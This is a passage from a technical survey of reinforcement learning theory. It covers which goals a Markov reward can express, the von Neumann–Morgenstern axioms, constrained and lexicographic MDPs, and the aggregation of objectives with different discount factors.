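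The agent must then receive the discounts as well as the rewards. Bowling and colleagues have the designer multiply each reward by all the earlier discounts before sending it, so the agent gets one number per step and maximises a plain sum. This keeps the standard interface between agent and environment, but the same event can then bring different rewards at different times. In the Safe and Risky problem, leaving b on the second step would bring 5, while in another environment, where the agent reached b later and left it on the fifth step, the same move would bring 10/16. The reward is Markov in the designer's description, but the agent can't predict it from its latest observation and action alone.

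### What the theorem settles

Part of the result comes from the assumptions rather than the axioms. Assumption 1 excludes goals about what an agent would do in situations that never arise, because such goals aren't preferences over histories. Abel, Dabney and colleagues had found two kinds of policy preference that no Markov reward can express, and according to Bowling and colleagues, one conflicts with assumption 2 and the other with temporal γ-indifference. A critic could accept the theorem and reply that the kind that conflicts with assumption 2 is still a goal. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of endless tasks is only one option and mention alternatives by Pitis and by Matthew Sobel. The examples with ties show that the choice of treatment can affect which policy is better.

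Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have documented many ways in which people violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that results from pursuing it, and that their theorem presumes goals that can be expressed rationally. This defence, like Pitis's, works for mistakes that the person would want to correct, but not for considered preferences, such as a settled dislike of risk that violates the independence axiom. It narrows Sutton's claim from all goals and purposes to those that fit the axioms.

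For people who doubt independence, Bowling and colleagues offer a weaker principle, sequential consistency. Under this principle, someone who plans to take a taxi rather than a bus if the train is late should still prefer the taxi once the train is late, whatever else might have happened. Bowling and colleagues consider sequential consistency much harder to reject than independence, and point out that constrained goals can violate even this weaker principle. But because sequential consistency does not imply independence, someone can accept it, reject independence, and have a goal that no reward represents.

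Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the theorem but argue that living things don't meet its conditions. They describe an organism's ultimate goal as persisting long enough to reproduce. They conclude that completeness fails, because evolution has many solutions to this problem and nothing makes grass better or worse than grasshoppers. This doesn't follow, because a pass-or-fail standard still compares any two outcomes, with all those that pass tied, and ranking lotteries by the probability of survival satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Grass and grasshoppers are incomparable as products of evolution, but a single organism's preference is over its own histories and doesn't have to rank grass against grasshoppers. Hamidi and Deacon's argument that drives such as hunger act as constraints is stronger,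 because constraints on expected quantities can break independence.

An agent can sensibly pursue some goals that violate the axioms, though not by maximising expected reward. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe someone who prefers any safe option to one that risks disaster, compares risky options only by the probability of disaster, and compares safe options by expected utility. This preference violates continuity. It also violates independence, because mixing the same chance of disaster into two safe options makes them equally good, even if one was better before. No reward expresses this preference, but Colaço Carr and colleagues show that optimal policies can still exist for such goals and satisfy recursive equations similar to Bellman's.

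Other researchers have used the same method with different outcomes. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axioms to preferences over distributions of returns, with a single fixed discount. Skalse and Abate, who also fix the discount, suggest that one could read their work on inexpressible tasks as a study of the practical consequences of these axiom systems.

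In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Mark Ho and David Abel (a co-author of the Markov reward theorem) compare rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, but gets one from rules that combine rewards into values and connect values to preferences. They call assumptions 1 and 2 "semantic axioms" and expect that other choices are possible and worth exploring. On this reading, the theorem describes what one language of goals can express under one choice of these rules.

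Abel and Ho give potential shaping as an example of a change in form that preserves meaning, like turning an active sentence into a passive one. In their illustration, a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours adds the goal of beating the previous day's time. Rewarding only the improvements would encourage the runner to slow down and speed up again, so slower days must carry a matching penalty. Shaping preserves the meaning of a reward function if that meaning is the behaviour that is optimal under it, but not if it is the full preference over histories in the Markov reward theorem. Shaping changes that preference because a day of improvement that was worth nothing by itself is now better than no day at all.

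## Which sets and orderings of policies a Markov reward can express

The Markov reward theorem starts from preferences over histories, without reference to any environment, whereas Abel and colleagues start from a given environment. In their setup, a designer, Alice, knows the environment's states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, and wants an agent, Bob, to perform a task there. Alice can think of the task however she likes, but Bob only maximises expected return, so she needs a Markov reward on the given states under which Bob's returns match her task.

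### Three kinds of task

Alice compares deterministic policies by their expected return from a single start state. Her task can take one of three forms:

- Set of acceptable policies: Alice divides the policies into good and bad. By the strict standard, all good policies must tie for the highest expected return. By the loose standard, every good policy must only have a higher return than every bad one.
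- Partial order on policies: Alice says of some pairs of policies which is better, or that they are equally good, and leaves other pairs uncompared.
- Partial order on trajectories: Alice does the same for sequences of N states and actions. She might want Bob to reach the goal safely within 30 steps or, failing that, a halfway point within 20.

The two standards for acceptable policies can give different answers. Suppose a robot moves back and forth between a north room and a south room, starting in the north. In each room it either plays music or keeps quiet, and then it moves to the other room. It should play music in at least one room. With γ = 1/2, a reward of 1 for music and 0 for quiet gives these returns:

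| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Music in both rooms | 2 |
| Music only in the north | 4/3 |
| Music only in the south | 2/3 |
| Quiet in both rooms | 0 |

This reward meets the loose standard, but no reward meets the strict one. If music in both rooms tied with music in either room alone, then music and quiet would be worth the same in each room, so quiet in both rooms would tie as well.

### Music in exactly one room

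Now suppose the robot should play music in exactly one of the rooms. No Markov reward expresses this task by either standard. Abel and colleagues use an abstract version of it, "take different actions in the two states", to prove that each of the three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

The proof relies on policy improvement, a standard result about MDPs. If a policy is suboptimal from some state, we can change its action in a single state and get a policy that is at least as good from every state. Suppose some reward makes both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones.

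1. Some policy is best from every state, and it must be acceptable. Say it is music only in the north. (For the other policy, swap the rooms.)
2. Now take music only in the south. If this policy is not best from every state, changing its action in one room gives a policy at least as good. But the change leads to music in both rooms or quiet in both, and both of these are unacceptable.
3. If it is also best from every state, then music and quiet are both optimal in each room. All four policies tie, which again contradicts the assumption.

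The argument doesn't depend on the discount factor or on how the robot moves between the rooms, so Alice can't solve the problem by choosing those. Two-step trajectories have the same problem, because the returns of "music, quiet" and "quiet, music" add up to the same total as those of "music, music" and "quiet, quiet", so the first two can't both be higher than the last two.

More generally, it must be possible to get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, with every policy along the way also acceptable. In a grid world, the task "always move in the same direction" has four acceptable policies, and any two of them differ in every square. No reward can therefore make exactly these four policies acceptable, although a reward can express "always move north".

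*The syntax and semantics of goals* informally restates the theorem as the claim that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. This is too strong, because an environment with one state and two actions has only two policies, and a reward can make either one better or make them tie.

Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to a violation of temporal γ-indifference. After music in the north, quiet in the south is better than music in the south, but after quiet in the north it is worse. Under the axiom, an earlier transition t multiplies the gap between two futures by γ(t), which can shrink the gap but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues discuss only one of the two first actions, but the contradiction appears only when both are considered. The task also violates memorylessness, so allowing multipliers above 1 wouldn't help. Recording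 the robot's last action in the state would.

### A state that the agent never reaches

In the other, simpler counterexample, the robot can stay in the north forever. Alice accepts only the policy that stays there and would play music if it were ever in the south. A second policy also stays in the north but would keep quiet in the south. The two policies have the same return under every reward, so no reward can make the first one better.

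This task conflicts with Bowling and colleagues' assumption 2 because the two policies produce the same lottery over histories of every length. If Alice cares about the difference because someone might carry the robot to the south room, she can give that event a small probability in the model. A reward for playing music there would then distinguish the policies.

### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

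For a particular environment and task, a computer can determine whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's expected return is the sum of d(s,a)r(s,a), and the discounted frequencies d(s,a) are known once the policy is given. The requirement that π₁ beat π₂ by at least ε is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards:

Σ r(s,a)[d₁(s,a) − d₂(s,a)] ≥ ε.

Linear programming finds the rewards that satisfy all such inequalities with the largest possible ε. The rewards must be bounded, because otherwise scaling them up would increase ε without limit. If the largest ε is positive, the rewards express the task, and if it is 0, no reward does.

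Let x be what playing music in the north room adds to the robot's return, and y what playing it in the south room adds. Music only in the south must beat quiet in both rooms by at least ε, so y ≥ ε. Music only in the north must beat music in both rooms by at least ε, so x ≥ x + y + ε, or y ≤ −ε. Both bounds on y can hold only if ε ≤ 0.

Algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a partial order, each comparison on Alice's list becomes one constraint. A set of acceptable policies looks harder, because 20 states with 3 actions each allow about 3.5 billion policies, and nearly all of them may be outside the set.

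Abel and colleagues compare the good policies only with their "fringe", the bad policies that differ from some good policy in one state. With 20 states and 3 actions, each good policy has at most 20 × 2 = 40 such neighbours. (Their own bound, the number of actions for each good policy, leaves out the number of states, but the total is polynomial either way.) Suppose every good policy beats every fringe policy. Then it also beats all the other bad ones:

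1. Start from a good policy and improve it one state at a time. The first policy outside the good set would be in the fringe and have a lower return, which is impossible. The process therefore ends at a good policy that is best from every state.
2. Any other policy that is best from every state must also be good. We can turn the first into the second one state at a time, and every policy along the way is equally good, so none of them can be in the fringe.
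3. Now improve any bad policy until it is best from every state. It ends in the good set, so it passes through the fringe first. The original policy is no better than that fringe policy, which is worse than every good one.

The method works only if rewards can take any value. If each reward must be 0 or 1, deciding whether a suitable reward exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Abel and colleagues prove this by turning a logic puzzle into a task. Each true-or-false variable gets two end states and an action that leads to either of them with equal probability. Alice ranks this action above a guaranteed reward of 0 and below a guaranteed reward of 1, so exactly one of the two end states must have reward 1. The condition "x, y or z is true" becomes an action that leads to three end states with equal probability, which Alice ranks above a guaranteed reward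 of 0. Finding rewards that fit these rankings is then equivalent to solving the puzzle.

Alice may also want one reward for several environments with the same states and actions. She can put the constraints for all of them into a single linear program, but it may have no solution even if each environment has one on its own. In Abel and colleagues' example, the agent starts in state x or y at random and should take action 1 in x and action 2 in y. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, the effects are reversed. An agent following this policy ends up and stays in x in the first environment and in y in the second, so no reward that depends only on the state can favour the policy in both. A reward of 1 for each prescribed action would work in both environments, so the example doesn't apply to rewards that can depend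 on actions. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for such rewards, but they don't prove it.

### Which policies can be optimal together

Skalse and Abate describe exactly which sets of policies can be the optimal policies for some reward when stochastic policies are included. Each state must have at least one permitted action, and the set must consist of all policies that take only permitted actions. This result requires "optimal" to mean best from every state, because a policy that is best only from the start state may do anything in states it never visits.

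If a set has this form, a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others makes exactly its members optimal. Conversely, the set of all optimal policies always has this form. Optimal policies all have the same values, so whether an action is optimal in one state doesn't depend on which optimal action the agent takes in another.

Any deterministic policy has this form, with one permitted action in each state. But no reward makes a random policy the only optimal one. If playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, then all three moves are permitted, so always playing rock is also optimal. People randomise in this game because an opponent could exploit a predictable player, but an MDP has no opponent who chooses a strategy in response to the player's policy.

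The same result lets us count expressible sets. In an environment with four states and three actions, where the agent reaches every state under every policy, there are 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies, and each can be the only optimal one. Two policies can be the only deterministic optima if they differ in exactly one state, which is true of 324 of the 3,240 pairs, or 10%. Of the 85,320 sets of three policies, 108 are expressible, or about 0.1%. No reward has exactly five deterministic optimal policies, because the number of optimal policies is a product of four whole numbers from 1 to 3.

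### How often random tasks are expressible

Abel and colleagues also ran experiments to estimate what share of tasks a Markov reward can express. Their basic environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random transition probabilities. They varied six factors: the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies, and how much those policies differed. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and tested each set by both standards.

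Some sets were inexpressible in nearly every setting, so the problem isn't limited to specially constructed examples. More sets passed the loose standard than the strict one. The share of expressible sets fell as the number of acceptable policies grew, as the counts above suggest. It fell most strikingly as the acceptable policies became more different from each other, which makes them harder to connect by changes in single states. Abel and colleagues caution that the trends may depend on their choice of environment. Designers also don't pick acceptable policies at random, so we can't infer from the experiment how often a real task would be inexpressible.

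In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues used the linear program to design a reward for the four-by-three grid world with a destination and a fire. The agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were very cautious: next to the fire, the agent moved at right angles to the direct route and relied on slipping to make progress. They trained agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, for 250 episodes of 10 steps, and repeated this 50 times.

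With the designed reward, the agents quickly learned one of the acceptable policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the destination and −1 for the fire, they ended slightly short of fully matching one, because that reward favours somewhat different behaviour. The comparison shows that the designed reward works, but it isn't a fair test of learning speed because, as Abel and colleagues acknowledge, the designed reward already contains a good deal of knowledge about the right policies.

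### Tasks about what the agent could do

An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" requires only that the agent could return, whereas an ordinary reward depends on what actually happens. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what could or must be the case. They formalise these tasks with a modal reward, which takes the transition probabilities as an input along with the state and action. For example, the reward could be 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the agent can't get back to the start.

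According to their Theorem 3, for any particular transition probabilities, some ordinary reward orders the policies in the same way as the modal reward. But unless the modal reward is "vacuous", no single ordinary reward does so for all transition probabilities.

The first part is easy to prove, because the designer can insert the actual transition probabilities into the modal reward. The second is true by definition, since Skalse and Abate call a modal reward vacuous if one ordinary reward gives the right order in every case. The theorem is therefore interesting only if some natural tasks are not vacuous, and the following one isn't. Suppose a robot can go down to a cellar and stay there, or never go down. Going down earns 1 if the robot could come back up and −1 if it couldn't, so it is the better choice if the cellar door opens from the inside and the worse one if the door locks. But each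 policy leads to the same states and actions whether or not the door locks, so an ordinary reward gives the same returns in both cases and can't reverse the order.

A designer who knows the house can still write a suitable reward. Skalse and Abate reply that the designer would have to list every state from which the robot can return, although much of the purpose of reinforcement learning is to let agents work in unknown environments. They also give a practical reason to want modal tasks. An agent trained in a simulator to avoid unsafe states may go near them if the simulator understates the danger. An agent trained to avoid states from which it could quickly enter an unsafe one keeps a margin for such errors.

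Skalse and Abate sketch how an agent could learn such tasks, though they haven't tested the method. Alongside the main task, the agent learns the best value it could achieve on one or more side tasks. If the agent should avoid states close to danger, the side task gives a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state, with a discount factor of 0.7. The best achievable value is then 1 if the agent could enter the unsafe state on the next step, and 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24 if getting there would take five steps. The designer subtracts this value from the main reward.

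To measure whether the agent can return to the start state, the side task gives a reward of 1 for entering it. Skalse and Abate suggest multiplying the main reward by a function of the side task's value that is 0 when return is impossible. This works only if the main rewards aren't negative. If each step has a reward of −1, multiplying by 0 removes the penalty, which gives the agent a reason to enter states it can't return from.

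### Markov rewards among other formalisms

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to Markov rewards. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. By its definition, one formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. Each ordering ranks all policies, including random ones. A designer who uses Markov rewards may also choose the discount factor.

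Each of the five formalisms in the table can provably express a task that the other four can't. The examples compare each one with Markov rewards.

| Formalism | What it uses to rank policies | An ordering that no Markov reward gives | Covers all Markov rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised reinforcement learning | Expected return minus a charge that depends on the action probabilities | An equal mix of rock, paper and scissors is the only optimum | Yes |
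| Outer nonlinear Markov rewards | Any function of the expected return | Taking Risky with probability 0.4 is the only optimum | Yes |
| Reward machines | Expected return, with rewards that can depend on a finite memory | Music in exactly one room is best | Yes |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a logical statement about the trajectory is true | Any chance of leaving a room is equally good, and better than none | No |
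| Limit average rewards | Long-run average reward per step | The same as for linear temporal logic | No |

The first three formalisms include Markov rewards as the special cases where the charge is 0, the function leaves the return unchanged, and the memory stores nothing, respectively. In the Safe and Risky problem, the expected return is 2 + q/2, where q is the probability of taking Risky. A function that ranks policies by how close their expected return is to 2.2 makes q = 0.4 the only optimum.

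Linear temporal logic describes trajectories with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Suppose an agent leaves a room with probability q on each step and never comes back. If q is above 0, the agent eventually leaves with probability 1, and its long-run average reward is the reward outside. If q is 0, it never leaves. Linear temporal logic and long-run average reward can therefore both rank all positive values of q equally and above 0. Expected discounted return changes continuously with q, so it can't be the same for all positive values and lower at 0.

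Markov rewards can also express orderings that these two formalisms can't. If nothing is random, a logical statement about the trajectory is either true or false, so it sorts policies into at most two levels. A Markov reward can rank three policies strictly. Long-run averages ignore what happens before the agent reaches the absorbing state, so Safe and Risky tie whatever the rewards are. *The syntax and semantics of goals* lists average reward as more expressive than Markov reward, but under Subramani and colleagues' definition, neither can express every ordering the other can.

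The broadest of the 17 formalisms lets a designer specify any complete ordering of policies directly. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms in their comparison is tractable to optimise in general. They also point out a limit on learning rewards from people. The usual reward model takes a transition and outputs a number, so it assumes a Markov reward. If a Markov reward can't express a person's ordering of policies, such a model can't represent that ordering, however much data it is trained on.

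## Several objectives, constraints and incomplete preferences

People often describe a goal by several quantities. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. A designer can write a separate reward function for each aim, but then needs a rule that combines them into one ranking of policies. A weighted sum is one such rule, though most others violate an axiom that a scalar Markov reward requires.

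| Goal | Axiom it violates |
|---|---|
| Make the smallest of several expected returns as large as possible | Independence |
| Meet as many thresholds as possible | Independence, sometimes also continuity |
| Maximise one expected return while keeping another above a limit | Independence and continuity |
| Put one aim strictly before another | Continuity |
| Treat some aims as incomparable | Completeness |
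| Add up aims with different discount factors | Memorylessness |

### Weighted sums

Skalse and Abate consider k reward functions R₁, …, Rₖ in the same MDP, with the same discount factor, and a rule that ranks all policies by their expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ. Their Theorem 1 states that if a scalar Markov reward gives the same policy order as the rule, then so does some weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ. Therefore, if no weighted sum with fixed weights gives the rule's order, no scalar Markov reward does.

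The proof again uses a policy's discounted frequencies d(s,a). Suppose a reward R, with expected return J, gives the same order as the rule.

1. If two policies have the same J₁, …, Jₖ, the rule ranks them equally, so they also have the same J.
2. All these expected returns are linear in the frequencies. Around a policy that gives every action positive probability, any small change in the frequencies that leaves J₁, …, Jₖ the same must also leave J the same.
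3. A linear function that stays the same whenever k other linear functions do is a weighted sum of them, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the order.

This is a counterpart of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem, with reward functions in place of people. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) uses a version that assumes only Pareto indifference, which means that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Under this weaker assumption, the group's utility is still a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, but some weights may be negative. For example, if everyone except a sociopath is indifferent between two lotteries, the group may prefer the one the sociopath likes less.

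Step 1 of the proof corresponds to Pareto indifference. But Theorem 1 doesn't follow directly from Harsanyi's result, which covers finitely many outcomes and all lotteries over them. An MDP can have infinitely many trajectories, and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

To test the theorem on a max-min objective, suppose an agent has one portion of food, which it gives to a cat with probability q and to a dog otherwise. One reward function is 1 if the cat eats and the other is 1 if the dog eats, so the expected returns are q and 1 − q. Ranking policies by the smaller of the two makes q = 1/2 the best choice. A weighted sum, w₁q + w₂(1 − q), is linear in q, so its maximum is at q = 0 or q = 1 unless all values of q tie. Independence fails because feeding the cat for certain is exactly as good as feeding the dog for certain, but a coin toss between them is better than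 either. Skalse and Abate prove that max-min has a scalar reward only if one of the reward functions gives the lowest expected return under every policy, in which case the others never affect the ranking.

A threshold leads to the same problem. Suppose policies are ranked only by whether the cat's chance of eating is at least 0.6. All policies with q below 0.6 tie, and all the others tie at a higher level. A straight line that is flat below 0.6 is flat everywhere, so no weights give this ranking. Independence fails here too. Feeding the cat for certain is better than feeding it half the time. But if we mix each option equally with feeding the dog, the cat's chances become 0.5 and 0.25, which are both below 0.6, so the two mixtures tie.

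### Constraints

A constrained MDP has one reward function to maximise and others whose expected returns must meet a minimum. Suppose a taxi company wants to maximise expected earnings, r₁, while keeping the expected change in battery charge, r₂, at or above 0. The company prefers any option that meets this constraint to any that doesn't. The taxi can park, drive a passenger or charge its battery, and charging gives r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1.

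| Option | Expected r₁ | Expected r₂ | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Drive | 2 | −1 | No |
| Half Park, half Charge | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half Drive, half Charge | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Parking is better than driving, because driving breaks the limit. But suppose the taxi will charge instead if a fair coin lands tails. The mixture of driving and charging is then better than the mixture of parking and charging. This reversal violates independence, because whether the taxi may drive on heads depends on what it would have done on tails. If the coin lands heads and the company then applies the limit to the drive alone, the company will want to abandon its plan.

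Continuity fails as well. Take three options with (r₁, r₂) equal to (3, 0), (1, 0) and (0, −1). The first is best, and the third is worst because it breaks the limit. Continuity requires some mixture of the first and third to be exactly as good as the second. But any mixture that gives the third a positive probability breaks the limit and is worse than the second, and the only remaining case is the first option itself, which is better than the second.

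Constrained MDPs are a special case of convex MDPs, where the goal is a convex function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a reward that depends only on the state and action, and not on time, can't express every such goal.

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) illustrates the difficulty with a two-state example. In the left state, the agent can stay, which makes both rewards 0, or move right, which gives r₁ = 1 and r₂ = −1. In the right state, it can only stay, and both rewards are 1. The expected r₂ must be at least 0, and for simplicity only the first step counts.

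Suppose the agent starts on the left 80% of the time and moves right from there with probability x. Its expected r₁ is 0.2 + 0.8x and its expected r₂ is 0.2 − 0.8x. The limit requires x ≤ 1/4, so the best policy sets x = 1/4 and has an expected r₁ of 0.4. Always moving right breaks the limit, and never moving right earns only 0.2. If the agent starts on the left 60% of the time, the best x is 2/3. An ordinary MDP, by contrast, always has a deterministic policy that is best for every start distribution.

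No Markov reward can make x = 1/4 the only optimal policy, because that policy is random. This includes the reward r₁ + λr₂, which replaces the constraint with a weight λ on r₂. Under this reward, moving right is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0, so the agent always moves if λ is below 1 and never moves if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 every policy ties, including the one that always moves and violates the constraint.

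Szepesvári describes algorithms that adjust the penalty weight λ during training. They raise λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lower it while the agent is below the limit. The agent always learns from a scalar reward, but that reward changes as λ changes.

An agent with a memory can't do better than a memoryless agent that can randomise. For any policy that depends on the past, with frequencies d(s,a), we can define a policy π that ignores the past by setting π(a|s) to d(s,a) divided by the total frequency of s. π has the same frequencies as the original policy, so it has the same expected return under every reward function. The argument also applies to max-min. A max-min agent may need to take account of how much of each reward it has already received, as Skalse and Abate suggest, but only if it can't randomise.

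Randomising may be unacceptable for other reasons. Szepesvári notes that if a website chooses at random what each visitor sees, the result is hard to explain or reproduce. But excluding random policies makes the problem much harder. Deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, while with random policies allowed and a shared discount factor, the question reduces to a set of linear inequalities.

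Constraints can also express tasks that a Markov reward can't, such as playing music in exactly one of two rooms. In the earlier example, the robot alternates between the rooms, starting in the north, and γ is 1/2. Suppose the reward for music is 3/4 in the north and 3/2 in the south. The return is then 1 for music in only one room, 2 for both and 0 for neither. Requiring the return to be at least 1 and at most 1 leaves exactly the two acceptable deterministic policies. According to Skalse and Abate, Shuwa Miura proved in 2022 that constraints are strictly more expressive than Markov rewards for separating good policies from bad ones.

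### Strict priorities

Under a constraint, a policy gets no credit for doing better than the limit. Someone might instead want as much safety as possible and compare earnings only between equally safe policies. Such a ranking is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

A lexicographic ranking can satisfy every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except continuity. Suppose someone prefers 50 euros to 10 euros, and 10 euros to a fatal crash. If safety comes first, a gamble between 50 euros and a crash is worse than a certain 10 euros whenever a crash has any positive chance, however small. If that chance is 0, the gamble is better, so no probability makes the two equally good, which violates continuity.

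In 1953 Melvin Hausner worked out what remains of the theory without continuity. As Shakerinava and colleagues state his theorem, a preference satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if some list of utilities (u₁, …, u_d) represents it, with expected values compared in order of priority. For two utilities, the permitted changes of scale are

u₁ → a₁u₁ + b₁ and u₂ → a₂u₂ + cu₁ + b₂,

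where a₁ and a₂ are positive and the other constants can be any numbers. Adding a multiple of u₁ to u₂ changes nothing, because u₂ matters only between lotteries with the same expected u₁. The preference therefore fixes no rate of exchange between the two.

Shakerinava and colleagues extend this theorem to sequences of events by adding memorylessness. If t is an event and τ is what follows it, then

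u(t·τ) = r(t) + Γ(t)u(τ),

where r(t) is a list of rewards, one for each priority, and the matrix Γ(t) replaces the single multiplier m(t). A lower priority may depend on higher ones, but not the other way round.

They also propose an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of a certain disaster is worse than any safe lottery. Combined with the other axioms, and with continuity among safe lotteries, it leads to just two utilities. For an event that doesn't end the sequence, they are

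u₁(t·τ) = u₁(τ) and u₂(t·τ) = [1 + u₁(τ)]r(t) + γ(t)u₂(τ).

Here u₁ is minus the probability of disaster, so 1 + u₁ is the probability of avoiding it. A reward of 10 followed by a 10% risk of disaster counts as 9, because a disaster cancels whatever the agent earned earlier.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that every finite lexicographic MDP has a deterministic, memoryless policy that is best from every state, which isn't guaranteed in constrained MDPs. The proof assumes that the diagonal entries of Γ, which act as discounts for each priority, are below 1. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover the Safety First model, where the first entry is 1 because a disaster is equally bad whenever it happens.

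For one known environment, a scalar reward may be enough to find the best lexicographic policy. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so their nonzero differences in safety have a minimum. If that minimum is 0.01 and expected earnings never differ by more than 50, any penalty above 5,000 for a disaster ranks these policies by safety first. The penalty can't rank all randomized policies correctly, because their differences in safety can be arbitrarily small.

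Strict priorities also require giving up any amount of a lower objective for the slightest gain in a higher one. If every trip carries some risk, a taxi that puts safety first never leaves the garage, however many people are waiting. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives that can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice.

### When optimal policies still exist

Full independence isn't necessary for optimal policies either. Colaço Carr and colleagues define a weaker condition, consistency. If A is at least as good as B and we mix both with the same lottery, the mixture with A must be at least as good as the mixture with B. Mixing can turn a strict preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

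The earlier preference that compares risky options only by their chance of disaster satisfies consistency but violates independence. The taxi company violates consistency because adding a chance of charging reverses its preference between parking and driving.

Consistency allows an agent to plan backwards over a fixed number of steps. Suppose the agent already has a best plan for every observation that could follow an action. Switching to these plans, one observation at a time, never makes the overall lottery worse. The agent can therefore find the best action at each history by considering only these plans for the later steps. Colaço Carr and colleagues define consistency for complete preferences, so their condition doesn't apply to an agent that finds some options incomparable.

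### Incomparable options

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues question whether every goal can satisfy this. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values, such as happiness and justice, that may have no common measure. Chang observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

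Being unable to compare two policies is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose someone scores three policies for happiness and justice as (3, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 3), and prefers one policy to another if and only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The second policy beats the first, but neither is comparable with the third. The person can't be indifferent between the first and third, because then the second would have to beat the third. This preference satisfies transitivity and independence but not completeness.

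Adding the two scores gives 4, 5 and 4. These totals agree with the one comparison this person makes, but they also rank the first and third policies as equal and the second above the third. Counting justice double gives 5, 6 and 7, which puts the third policy first. Either sum selects a policy that the person ranks below no other, so a scalar reward can guide the choice, but it adds comparisons the person never made.

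Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962, objecting that the axiom requires so much of the person whose preferences it describes. But incomplete preferences can lead to bad sequences of choices. An agent might exchange (3, 1) for (1, 3), and then (1, 3) for (2, 1). Neither exchange goes against a preference, but the agent ends up with (2, 1), which is worse than the (3, 1) it started with. A complete and transitive ranking prevents this, as does refusing any option worse than one given up earlier, though the agent then has to remember its past choices.

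### Adding up aims with different discount factors

Even a simple sum of rewards can cause problems if the objectives have different discount factors. Pitis gives the example of someone who can either work or play each day. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 that day, with a discount factor of 0.5, and working gives a reward of 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The value of a plan is the sum of the discounted returns from work and play.

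| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Seen from today, tomorrow's play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and tomorrow's work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. But tomorrow, the same calculation will again favour playing for one day and then working. Someone who recalculates every morning will play forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

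The sum violates memorylessness. After a day of play, working forever is better than playing once more and then working, by 3.20 to 3.18. Without that first day, working forever has a value of 3.00 and playing once before working has a value of 3.20, so the preference reverses. No Markov reward with a fixed discount can represent these preferences, although such a reward can represent each aim separately.

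Pitis proves that if there are three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two, no method of combining individual preferences meets all of the following conditions. The individual and combined preferences must all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, which requires today's and tomorrow's preferences about tomorrow's plans to agree. The method must also satisfy Pareto indifference, take every individual into account and work for any individual preferences.

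For two individuals, the main step is as follows:

1. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ plus a constant.
2. Choose two plans for tomorrow that the first individual finds equally good and the second doesn't. Let D be the difference in value for the second individual.
3. Put the same action before both plans. For the second individual, the difference is now γ₂D, so the combined values differ by w₂γ₂D.
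4. The combined preference must have its own discount γ. Tomorrow's combined difference is w₂D, so today's is γw₂D. Therefore γ = γ₂.
5. Exchanging the two individuals gives γ = γ₁, so their discounts must be equal.

If the discounts are equal, adding the rewards works. If they differ, Pitis concludes that the combined reward must depend on more than the current state and action. For example, a household robot that serves a patient person and an impatient one would have to take the past into account. Pitis leaves open whether there is one objectively right discount for everyone, which would remove the conflict.

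Different discount factors also make constraints harder to handle. Szepesvári cites Eugene Feinberg's theorem that if each constraint has its own discount factor, it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy satisfies them all, even when policies may randomise.

### Do choices already imply a scale?

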